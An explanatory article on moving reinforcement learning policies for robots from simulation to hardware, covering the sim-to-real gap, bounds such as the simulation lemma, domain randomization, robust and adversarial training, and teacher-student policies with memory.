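# Moving reinforcement learning policies from simulation to the real world: domain randomization and learning from target-domain interaction

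## Why do policies trained in a simulator fail in the real world?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions maximize a numerical reward. In robotics, most of the trials take place in a simulator, where they are fast and inexpensive and falls cause no damage. Engineers then install the resulting policy, the rule that chooses the actions, on a physical machine. This often works. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a policy that walked a humanoid robot outdoors with no training outside simulation, and a drone controller that beat human world champions at racing with the help of corrections from real flights. In other cases, a policy that did well in simulation makes the real robot slip, overshoot or not move at all. The cause is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator and the real system.

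### A robot that learns to walk

The Open Ant, a small four-legged robot, illustrates these terms. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents the robot, built for reinforcement learning research, and a simulated copy in the physics engine MuJoCo. The robot weighs 1.2 kg and has two motors in each leg. The state consists of 24 numbers that the program reads at every time step: the angles and speeds of the eight joints, six readings from a motion sensor in the body, and two numbers that give the direction in which the robot should walk. The action is a set of eight target positions, one for each joint. The reward is the distance the robot has moved in the wanted direction since the previous step. The policy maps each state to an action, and the dynamics are the rule, usually a probability distribution, that gives the next state after an action in a given state. The motors,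 legs and floor determine the dynamics of the physical robot, while code determines those of the simulated copy.

A lunge can gain a centimetre now but leave the legs in a useless position. Learning algorithms therefore maximize the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, rather than the immediate reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One of the Open Ant's two learning algorithms uses γ = 0.99, so the weights on the rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. This gives the policy an effective planning horizon of about 100 steps, or 12 seconds of walking at 0.12 seconds a step.

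Many algorithms also learn a critic, which estimates the discounted return that follows a given action in a given state. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. The algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The estimates of a critic trained in a simulator therefore depend on the simulator's dynamics.

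A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost c(s, a) and a limit d. The policy must maximize the expected discounted reward while keeping the expected discounted cost, E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], at or below d. For the Ant, a designer could assign a cost of 1 to every step in which a motor is too hot, and train a second critic to predict that cost. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that respects it can still overheat a motor on some runs if the motors stay cool enough on others. The average also depends on the dynamics, so a policy that stays within the limit in simulation may exceed it on the robot.

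### Where simulator and robot part ways

The source domain is the environment where experience is easy to collect and most training happens, here the simulator. The target domain is the environment where the policy has to work. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, defines the two domains in the usual way, as Markov decision processes with the same states, actions, rewards and starting conditions but different dynamics. A policy that works from images can also fail solely because rendered images lack many of the flaws of real cameras, but the subject here is the dynamics.

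Sometimes a simulator's equations are adequate but the values in them are wrong, typically those for friction, mass or delay. Lupu and colleagues measured floor friction by placing the robot on a tilted plate of the same material, and measured motor stiffness with a kitchen scale. They also found that the motor in the cheaper version of the robot responds one time step late. Their simulator does not yet include that delay, so it effectively treats the delay as zero. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, an older review of the field, note that simulators often underestimate friction. The learned motor commands can then be too weak to get the robot moving.

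Missing physics is harder to correct, because tuning parameters can't add an effect that the equations leave out. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), simulators tend to treat limbs as perfectly rigid, reduce contact to points and springs, and assume that motors deliver the commanded torque at once. They rarely model batteries, whose voltage sags under load, so a real robot may lack torque when it tries to accelerate hard. For a robotic hand, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists play in the transmission, nonlinear motor control, response delays and oversimplified contact surfaces as sources of mismatch. He and Xu consider such structural errors the hardest to deal with. Their example is ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose developers replaced the simulator's formula for the motors with a neural network. Policies trained in the improved simulator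 worked on the real robot without further training, and could get it back on its feet after a fall.

The target domain can also change while the robot is at work, so even a simulator that matched the new robot perfectly would become inaccurate as the robot wore. As the Open Ant learned, it wore holes in its feet and ground fine dust out of the fibreboard floor, and the dust altered the friction. In a stress test with stalled joints, a knee motor on the cheaper version reached 72 °C after about half an hour and shut down. Neither dust nor motor temperature is among the 24 numbers that the policy receives by default, so the same action begins to have a different result even when those numbers are the same.

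*Physical AI* (2026) recommends looking for dynamics mismatches by replaying the same commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses. This test covers only the replayed commands, so it can miss mismatches that matter once training starts to produce unusual commands.

### How small errors add up

A policy's actions affect the states it acts on later. If a robot's foot slips slightly further in reality than in simulation, the next action starts from a slightly different posture, and the difference may grow with each action. The simulation lemma bounds the total loss in performance. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002 for algorithms that build a model of an unknown environment as they explore it.

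The now common form of the lemma measures the error in the dynamics by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that this distance is at most δ for every state and action, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the simulator has the rewards right. The return of any policy in the simulator then differs from its return in reality by at most

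γδ / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the simulator assigns at most 1% of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, but the bound on lost return is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99, out of a maximum possible return of 100.

The misplaced hundredth of probability may lead to a state from which the robot earns no further reward, when the simulator predicted a state worth the full 100. After one step of discounting, that error lowers the expected return by up to 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99. An error of this size can occur at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 100, so the bound is 99. The horizon affects both the value at stake in each error and the number of errors, so moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 110 times as large, while the maximum return grows only tenfold.

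This is a bound on the worst case, and a loose one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the calculation counts the same probability as lost many times over. They track instead how much the simulated and the real distribution over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps, and the bound becomes

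1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For the same numbers, the bound is 100 − 50.25, or about 50. No smaller bound holds in general, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In a robot version of that case, the simulated robot earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the real one has a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently and earning nothing more. This 1% error in the simulator means the real robot's return is about half of what the simulator predicts.

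A loss this large requires every error to push towards failure and the failure to be permanent. Most slips don't meet these conditions. The Open Ant, for example, can keep walking after rolling onto its back if its knees have their full range of motion. Real losses are usually much smaller than the bound, but the bound shows that a small error per step does not guarantee a small error overall. The same calculation applies to a safety cost between 0 and 1, so a policy that stays well within a safety limit in the simulator may have no margin on the robot.

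Lobel and Parr also show that the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the policy that is best in reality by at most twice the bound for a single policy. In the example, that is 99.5 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee.

### Training favours the errors that pay

The lemma applies to every policy, including one picked at random. A trained policy, however, was selected for its high score in the simulator. That score is the policy's real return plus an error, which can be positive or negative. Selecting the highest score therefore favours policies with positive errors as well as good policies. Muratore and colleagues call the resulting optimism the simulation optimization bias. They report that it is always positive and that, on average, it shrinks as training covers more variants of the simulator.

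Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation for the Open Ant robot, chose ten with speeds spanning the range from 13 to 23 cm per second, and ran each on the physical robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction with some success, which is a good sign for the simulator. But their ranking changed, and the best policy in simulation came sixth on the robot. The exact ranks mean little with only ten policies, but a developer who chose a policy by its simulated performance would not have chosen the best one for the robot.

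Training can also select behaviour that is possible only in the simulator. In early experiments on the same robot, training produced policies that jittered the feet very fast. This made the simulated Ant slide forward and collect a high reward, but the physical Ant could not reproduce the motion. The team eliminated this behaviour by changing the softness and damping of the simulated contacts.

Such repairs deal with one exploit at a time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. After the developers fixed one bug in the environment, the agents found others, and eventually got past their opponents' forts by surfing on boxes.

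*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a related case with a robotic fish. The simplified fluid model did not distinguish a large, slow tail stroke from a small, fast flutter. Unconstrained training settled on the flutter, a kind of motion the model had not been fitted to. The researchers think that whatever a simulator cannot penalize becomes "free reward". This is plausible, but they never ran the fluttering policy on the robot.

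Improving a simulator's average accuracy does not ensure that policies trained in it will work in the real world. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, observe that a model can be 99% accurate overall but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. They propose judging a simulator by the largest difference between simulated and real return across all policies of interest.

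In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained policies inside neural networks that repeatedly predict the ANYmal robot's next state, using their own earlier predictions as input. Singh then tested the policies in a separate physics simulator. Every network that Singh had trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of a published network on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that walked. These results suggest that better prediction does not by itself produce better policies, although the tests used no hardware and a neural network may go wrong in ways that a conventional physics engine does not.

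### Prepare beforehand, or learn from the real system

Careful measurement and better models are worthwhile, but Muratore and colleagues report a consensus that simulator accuracy alone will not close the gap between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, since a policy can succeed if it tolerates the remaining differences.

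A developer can train a policy to tolerate differences between the simulator and the real world before deploying it. Domain randomization trains one policy on many varied simulators, in the hope that the real robot will behave like one of them or close to it, and deploys the policy unchanged. This avoids running an untrained policy on the real robot, but the developer has to decide in advance what to vary and by how much.

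The alternative is to use experience from the target domain. Off-dynamics reinforcement learning combines a lot of simulated experience with a little real experience, while fine-tuning continues to update a simulation-trained policy on the robot. Real experience can correct errors that no one foresaw. For example, a jittering foot that doesn't move the robot forward earns no reward on a real floor. The drawback is that the policy controls a physical machine while it is still learning. Lupu and colleagues found that the Open Ant can learn to walk from scratch in about an hour on the hardware, and when a leg broke during one trial, they repaired it within ten minutes. Such mistakes are much less acceptable with a heavier robot or one that works near people.

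## How does domain randomization prepare a policy for dynamics it has never met?

Domain randomization replaces the single simulator with a family of simulators that share the same equations but have different values in them. The developer lists the parameters that could be wrong, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and chooses a probability distribution p(ξ) over their values, where ξ stands for one complete set. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected discounted return of a policy with network weights θ in the simulator with parameters ξ. Ordinary training maximizes J(θ, ξ₀) for one best guess ξ₀. Domain randomization maximizes the average over the whole family:

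J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

The policy does not receive ξ, so it cannot choose the right behaviour for each simulator and can score well only with behaviour that works in most of them. Muratore and colleagues compare this to regularization, the practice of keeping a learner from fitting accidental features of its training data. They also interpret p(ξ) as the developer's uncertainty about the real robot.

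### The training loop

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. The reward was 0 when the puck lay within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a target position and a set of dynamics parameters, and keep both for the whole episode.
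2. Run the current policy for 100 steps, about four seconds of simulated time.
3. Store the episode together with the parameters that produced it.
4. Take a batch of stored episodes. In most of them, replace the target with a position that the puck actually reached, so that failed pushes also contain some successes to learn from.
5. Update the critic, which receives the dynamics parameters as an extra input.
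6. Shift the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, then start again with a new draw.

The critic can use the true parameters because it is needed only during training, when the simulator's settings are known. With them, it can distinguish a poor push from a good push on an unusually heavy puck. The policy never receives these parameters because it has to work on the real arm, where they are not available.

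Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on 100 processor cores. The team then ran the policies on the real arm without further training. A network trained in a single simulator failed in all 10 trials. The same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with a memory of earlier steps succeeded in 89% of 28. The samples are small, but the difference between none and two thirds is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had done little to calibrate the simulator, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently given the same commands.

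### What developers vary

Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters in all, because each link and joint of the arm has its own. The main ranges were wide:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm link | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Gains of the motor controller | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real one weighed about 0.2 kg) |
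| Friction coefficient of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Height of the table | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Time between actions | 0.04 s plus a random delay averaging 0.001 to 0.008 s |

They also added random noise to every sensor reading. They sampled masses, damping, friction and gains on a logarithmic scale, which makes half the default value as likely as twice the default.

To find out which of these mattered, the team retrained the policy with memory, each time with one item held fixed, and tested it on the arm again. Success fell from 89% to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. The largest losses came from fixing the timing and removing the sensor noise, two things a developer might not randomize if they think of dynamics as masses and friction.

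Which parameters to randomize depends on the task. According to Muratore and colleagues, most work on walking robots emphasizes the terrain and the contact between foot and ground, while drones benefit from simulated gusts of wind. The usual practice is to redraw the parameters once per episode, although no rigorous theory supports it. Redrawing them at every step can cause unrealistic motion. If the cubes in a simulated stack change size between steps, they lose contact or overlap, and the physics engine pushes them apart. Delays and sensor noise are exceptions because they also fluctuate in reality, and Peng and colleagues varied both at every step.

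Most developers also draw each parameter independently of the others, which is simple but ignores correlations between parameters in real machines. For example, a heavier version of a robot often has stronger motors, but independent draws will produce many heavy robots with weak motors.

### One command for many joints

A single joint can illustrate how averaging over simulators affects a policy. A command u moves the joint by k·u, where k is a property of the joint that the policy does not know. The goal is to move the joint by exactly 1, and the loss is (1 − k·u)². A developer who trains only on a best guess of k = 1 will get a policy that outputs u = 1, which has zero loss if the guess is right.

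Now let training draw k = 0.5 or k = 1.5 with equal chance. The mean loss is

½(1 − 0.5u)² + ½(1 − 1.5u)² = 1 − 2u + 1.25u²,

which is smallest at u = 0.8. The weak joint then moves 0.4 and loses 0.36, while the strong joint moves 1.2 and loses 0.04, for a mean of 0.20. The command u = 1 would lose 0.25 on both. No single command can bring the mean below 0.20, because the weak joint needs u = 2 and the strong joint needs u = 0.67.

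The command 0.8 is perfect for a joint with k = 1.25, even though training never included one. For any k between 0.5 and 1.5, the loss is at most 0.36. This is the simplest form of robustness, in which a command chosen for the two ends of a range also works tolerably in between. It may not work outside the range. At k = 3, the loss is 1.96, nearly twice the loss from not moving at all.

Randomization reduces performance when the best guess is correct. If the real joint has k = 1, the randomized command loses 0.04, while the best-guess command loses nothing. This gap grows with the range of k. When k is 0.1 or 1.9, the best command falls to 0.55, its mean loss rises to about 0.45, and its loss on a joint with k = 1 rises to 0.20. In general, if k has mean 1 and variance σ², the best command is 1/(1 + σ²) and its mean loss is σ²/(1 + σ²), so the move gets smaller as the simulators become more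 varied. The policy gives up performance on the likely robot to cope with unlikely ones, which roboticists call conservatism.

Most robots face an easier problem than the single command suggests, because a real policy acts many times and observes the result. Suppose the policy always commands c times the remaining distance. Each step then multiplies that distance by 1 − k·c. With c = 0.8, the factor is 0.6 for the weak joint and −0.2 for the strong one, so both approach the goal, and after five steps the weak joint is only 0.08 away. The rule converges for every k between 0 and 2.5, a range that extends well beyond the training values. The best-guess rule, c = 1, oscillates with growing error once k exceeds 2. Smaller corrections therefore keep the rule stable at larger values of k, but they slow the weaker joints. With c = 0.55, the limit rises to about 3.6, but a joint with k = 0.1 covers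 only about 5.5% of the remaining distance per step.

A policy that could infer k from its first movement would avoid most of this loss in performance, which is why many policies trained with domain randomization have a memory.

### Average-case and worst-case training

At u = 0.8, the weak joint's loss is nine times the strong joint's, an imbalance that minimizing the average loss allows. A developer who cares most about the worst-performing joint would instead choose u = 1.0, where both joints have a loss of 0.25. This lowers the worst loss from 0.36 to 0.25 but raises the mean from 0.20 to 0.25. Worst-case training aims to find the policy that maximizes the minimum return J(θ, ξ) over all ξ in the randomization range.

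This objective does not depend on how probable each value is, so one rare but extreme value in the range can determine the whole policy. Suppose that only one joint in a hundred has k = 0.5 and the rest have k = 1.5. Average-case training would choose u = 0.67, with a mean loss of about 0.004. Worst-case training would still choose u = 1.0, with a loss of 0.25 on every joint, to reduce the loss on the rare one. He and Xu judge that such conservatism helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise lowers performance unnecessarily.

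*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) proposed maximizing the average return over only the worst fraction ε of simulators. This objective, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk, is a compromise between ordinary domain randomization (ε = 1) and optimizing for the worst case (ε approaching 0). In each round, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable because the policy saw too few successes, so the researchers used all episodes for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the last 100.

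They tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia:

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile of returns |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1710 | 414 |
| All simulators (ε = 1) | 3224 | 1354 |
| Worst 10% (ε = 0.1) | 3063 | 2848 |
| Worst 5% (ε = 0.05) | 2889 | 2633 |

Training on the worst 10% lowered the mean return by 5% but more than doubled the return at the 10th percentile. Narrowing the training to the worst 5% reduced both. Most of the improvement over training in a single simulator came from randomization of any kind, which nearly doubled the mean return.

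To test how the policy handled a change it had not seen in training, the team fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training simulator, randomized the other three parameters, and then tested the policy with different masses. It still worked over a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when training had varied the mass too. A policy trained to tolerate one kind of error can therefore tolerate another, at least when both affect the motion in similar ways. All of these tests took place in simulation.

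Robust Markov decision processes take the worst case into the definition of the problem. Instead of one rule for the next state, each state and action has a set U(s, a) of possible rules, and the value of a state assumes the least favourable of them:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · min Σ P(s′) V(s′) ], with the minimum over all P in U(s, a).

The standard version takes the minimum separately in each state, so friction can be high where the robot needs to slide and low where it needs to grip, a combination that no single simulator in a randomized family would contain. Guarding against such combinations makes the guarantee stronger and the policy more cautious. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that most results in this tradition concern linear systems or problems with finitely many states, which often cannot capture the complexity of real tasks.

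An adversary can search for bad cases without anyone having to list them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats a modelling error as an extra force on the robot. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion. A second policy was trained to apply such forces to chosen points of the simulated body, and was rewarded whenever the first policy did badly. The two policies took turns learning. A cap on the force sets how pessimistic the training is. A cap of zero gives ordinary training, while a very high cap prevents the first policy from ever succeeding, so it learns nothing.

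In four of their five simulated tasks, the policies trained against an adversary also did better without disturbances; the fifth was too easy to separate the methods. However, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, observe that an unregulated adversary destabilizes training and often ruins performance under normal conditions. They train the adversary to maximize the ratio of the controller's cost to the squared size of the disturbance, so it benefits from a larger disturbance only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared size. On a simulated double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every level of force. It also did best in eight of nine combinations of changed masses, although training had varied only forces. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. The two findings about normal performance are compatible if the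 outcome depends on how well the designer limits the adversary, in which case the designer must also tune that limit.

### From random textures to a robot hand

Muratore and colleagues trace the idea of domain randomization to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and motors. Theirs was arguably the first controller learned in simulation and transferred to a real robot. Later methods vary the parameters of the simulator itself.

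Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied domain randomization to vision. They hypothesized that, with enough variability in simulation, the real world would look to the network like another variation. They trained a network to locate objects in hundreds of thousands of crude rendered images with random textures, lights and camera positions. On 480 real photographs, its average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects among clutter. The textures were deliberately unrealistic, so the result did not depend on realistic rendering.

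Peng and colleagues extended the method from images to dynamics later that year. But in 2018 work described by He and Xu, randomizing the dynamics alone did not get a four-legged robot to walk. The developers first had to improve the model of the robot's motors, and then randomized what remained uncertain.

Choosing the ranges by hand was also laborious and fragile. OpenAI had trained a robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another, and it averaged 18.8 targets before failing. After changes to the hand and the simulator, the same policy averaged 4.0. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves.

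Training begins with one simulator, calibrated to the real hand. At intervals the algorithm picks a parameter at random, sets it to the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the other parameters from their current ranges and scores the policy. Once it has enough scores for that end of the range, it compares their average with two thresholds. If the average is above the higher threshold, the algorithm moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below the lower threshold, the algorithm moves the end back in. The policy thus masters one simulator before it has to deal with many. New policies trained on wide, fixed ranges from the start learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed them further.

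By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², the width of the Rubik's Cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, and its mass from 36 to 158 g. A robot hand on Earth will never experience gravity of 6 m/s², but training with such values may still be useful because a policy that copes with them also has to tolerate more ordinary errors in weight and motor strength.

The fairest test compared two policies on the block task, with equal training time and computing power. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges reached 42.5 of 50 targets in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand. The policy trained with automatic ranges reached 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. A much longer and larger training run with automatic ranges raised the real-hand result to 32.0. All real-hand figures are averages of ten trials.

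On the Rubik's Cube, a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 successful moves, and one trained with automatic ranges and the same computing power averaged 3.8. A policy trained for months at a larger scale averaged 26.8. It completed a full scramble of 43 moves, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials. It relied on built-in sensors that measured the angles of the cube's faces, and it never completed a full scramble with cameras alone. Wider ranges clearly helped, but most of the gain coincided with much more computation.

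### Thousands of simulators at once

That computation has since become much faster. He and Xu date the change to about 2021, when the simulator Isaac Gym ran both physics and learning on a single graphics processor, a hundred to a thousand times faster than earlier systems. By 2022, researchers could train walking policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal on thousands of simulated copies in parallel. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground, and the policies worked on the real robot.

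Parallel simulators also make training more varied, because each copy can have its own randomly drawn parameters. To test how much this matters, As and colleagues trained two policies for the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, one with 128 randomized environments and the other with 8,192. Both scored about the same in simulation. On the real robot, the policy from 128 environments was less stable and earned a much lower reward, while the one from 8,192 worked well without further training.

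A likely explanation is that 128 draws cover a space of many parameters thinly, so a policy can suit those particular robots without suiting the ones in between. This agrees with the finding of Muratore and colleagues that simulated scores overestimate performance less as the number of simulator variants grows. However, the experiment involved only one type of robot, and running more simulators also changes the mix of experience in each update, so the number of parameter draws may not account for the whole difference. In either case, a developer could not tell from the score in simulation which policy would fail.

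The variety of training tasks matters as well as the variety of physics. In their main experiments, As and colleagues deliberately trained the Go1 policy on a narrower range of speed commands, up to 0.5 forward instead of 1.5. The policy was less robust on the real robot, even when given only commands from that range.

Simulation-trained policies now control far more complicated machines. He and Xu describe four-legged robots that do parkour using cameras, and hands that rotate objects between their fingers. Digit, the humanoid that walked outdoors, also withstood disturbances with no update to its network. The network takes a history of the robot's observations and actions as input. H2O lets a person steer the whole body of a Unitree H1 humanoid in real time by moving in front of an ordinary camera. Its successor, OmniH2O, adds control by virtual-reality headset and by spoken or written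 language, and HOVER, from 2025, combines several modes of control in one policy.

DrEureka, a 2024 system, uses a language model to design both the reward and the randomization ranges. Its designs matched those of human experts, and one let a four-legged robot balance on a yoga ball.

Few of these successes came from randomization alone. Digit's policy also uses memory, and ASAP, which taught a Unitree G1 humanoid agile whole-body movements, first corrected its simulator with recordings from the real robot. Walking is the most favourable case because simulators model it comparatively well.

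Tasks that depend on delicate contact or sliding remain harder. As and colleagues trained a Franka arm to pick up a cube from camera images and a small race car to park at speed. Both policies succeeded in simulation, but on the hardware the arm found and approached the cube and then often failed to grasp and lift it, and the car often overshot its parking place. A second learning algorithm, PPO, did no better without real-world training, so the choice of algorithm probably did not cause the failures. The team attributes the failed grasps mainly to contact between gripper and cube that the simulator did not model, along with remaining differences between rendered and real images. For the arm, they had randomized the lighting, camera position, colours and brightness, which could not prepare the policy for the unmodelled contact.

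## How can a policy adjust to new dynamics without further training?

For the joint that moves by k·u and has to move by exactly 1, the best first command was 0.8, a compromise between k = 0.5 and k = 1.5. The second command need not be a compromise, because the first movement reveals k. If the joint moves 0.4, then k is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The remaining distance is 0.6, and a command of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 covers it exactly. If the joint moves 1.2, then k is 1.5, and a command of −0.2/1.5, or about −0.13, brings it back to the target. After a first movement m, the correct second command is always

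(1 − m) ÷ (m / 0.8) = 0.8/m − 0.8.

The formula never changes, but it produces a different command for each joint. It reaches the target in two steps, whereas a fixed 80% correction left the weak joint short even after five. This works because the formula uses the earlier command and its result as well as the current position. The first command must be nonzero, because k can't be estimated from a joint that has received no command.

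A neural network policy can adjust to a robot's new dynamics if its input includes recent states and actions. It can then choose different actions on ice and on concrete, even from the same posture. This uses real experience, often less than a second of it, but the robot doesn't compute rewards or update the network's weights after simulated training. It therefore isn't learning by trial and error, and erasing the stored states and actions restores its original behaviour.

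### A simulator drawn once per episode

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes domain randomization as a latent Markov decision process, which is a set of Markov decision processes with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. Each episode uses one of these processes, chosen at random, and the policy has to act in it for H steps without being told which one it is.

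In a single Markov decision process, the best action depends only on the current state. Earlier transitions in a latent Markov decision process are evidence about the dynamics, so the best policy is usually history-dependent, meaning that it chooses each action based on all the states and actions so far in the episode.

A policy with memory can adjust to new dynamics by using the results of its earlier actions. Suppose a robot has to lift the same object repeatedly, and only a grip from the left holds in half of the simulators, while only a grip from the right holds in the other half. The object returns to the same place after each attempt, so the current state is the same every time. A policy without memory that chooses left with probability p succeeds at a rate of p in one kind of simulator and 1 − p in the other. For any p, it therefore fails at least half the time in one of them, or at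 least 500 times in 1,000 attempts on average. A policy with memory can try left and switch to right if that fails, so it fails at most once.

Real dynamics are noisier, and a policy can seldom identify them from a single attempt. For the general case, Chen and colleagues bound the sim-to-real gap, defined as the best possible return on the real system minus the return that the randomized policy earns there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are not discounted, so the gap cannot exceed the episode length H. They assume that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over all the simulators, and that one of those simulators exactly matches the real system.

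They also assume that the states communicate, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other within D steps on average, so no mistake is permanent. In their counterexample without this assumption, the first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to one that gives no reward forever, and the right choice differs between simulators. Memory doesn't help because the policy gets evidence about which simulator it is in only after making the one decision that affects its reward, and the gap grows in proportion to H. A robot that could break a leg on its first step would face a similar problem.

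The bounds, up to a constant factor, are:

| Set of simulators | Further assumption | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| M simulators | Separation: any two differ clearly, by at least δ, in some state and action | D·M³·log(MH)·log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M simulators | None | D·√(M³·H·log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many | Smoothness: simulators close to the real system give the policy similar returns | D·√(dₑ·H·log(H·N)) / ν + L·ε |

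In the first row, S is the number of states, and δ measures the summed difference between next-state probabilities. In the last row, dₑ and N measure how complex the set of simulators is, ν is the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance ε of the real system, and L limits how fast the return changes with that distance.

If the simulators are clearly different, the bound on the gap grows only with powers of log H in an episode of H steps, so the loss per step becomes negligible in a long episode. Without this separation, the bound grows roughly with √H, so an episode 100 times as long has a bound a little over 10 times as large. Telling apart two simulators that differ by a small amount x takes on the order of 1/x² steps, but a policy that confuses them loses only about x in reward per step. The worst case is therefore a difference of about 1/√H, which is too small to detect before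 the episode ends and leads to a total lost reward of about √H. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any policy, there is a problem of this kind where the gap is at least of order √(DMH).

The proof does not require knowing what the trained policy does. For the separated case, it compares that policy with a simpler one built by hand. The simpler policy visits the states and actions in which the simulators differ, rules out the simulators that do not match what it observes, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose that its gap is at most C in every simulator. The policy from domain randomization has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most C. No gap can be negative, so its gap on the real system is at most the sum of its gaps over all M simulators, which is at most M·C. With infinitely many simulators, the same argument divides C by ν instead of multiplying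 it by M.

Smoothness is needed because the policy with the best average performance may ignore a rare simulator. In another counterexample, one action is bad in every simulator except one, where it is the best. The policy never takes that action. Its memory can only use evidence that its own actions produce, so it cannot identify the exceptional simulator, and it again loses performance in proportion to H.

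These results explain why memory helps, but they give little indication of how well a particular robot will perform. With ten simulators and D = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound without separation exceeds H, and so guarantees nothing, until the episode has lasted 100,000 steps, more than half an hour at 50 actions a second. For a continuous family with five independent parameters, each with a one in ten chance of falling close to its real value, ν is one in 100,000. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten the bound for separated simulators to order M³·log(MH) but still object to its rapid growth with the number of simulators. They attribute this growth partly to uniform randomization, which ignores any data already available from the real system.

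### Teachers that know the physics

A recurrent network is the simplest policy with a memory. It carries a list of numbers from one time step to the next and updates it with each new observation. The most successful policy for the puck-pushing arm was a recurrent network.

For harder tasks, reinforcement learning alone may not teach a network to use its history. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) gave a network the last 20 sets of sensor readings from a simulated ANYmal robot on rough ground. The network failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time, so they split the training in two.

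The first step was to train a teacher policy with privileged information, meaning quantities that a simulator provides exactly but a robot cannot measure: the shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any external push. The teacher compresses this information into a short latent vector l, then chooses an action a from l and the ordinary sensor readings.

They then trained a student that receives only sensor readings, but up to two seconds of them. The student learns to reproduce both the teacher's action and its latent vector by minimizing

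(a_teacher − a_student)² + (l_teacher − l_student)².

During this stage, the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher supplies the correct answer for every state the student reaches. If the teacher controlled the robot, the data would contain few stumbles, and the student would not learn to recover from its own.

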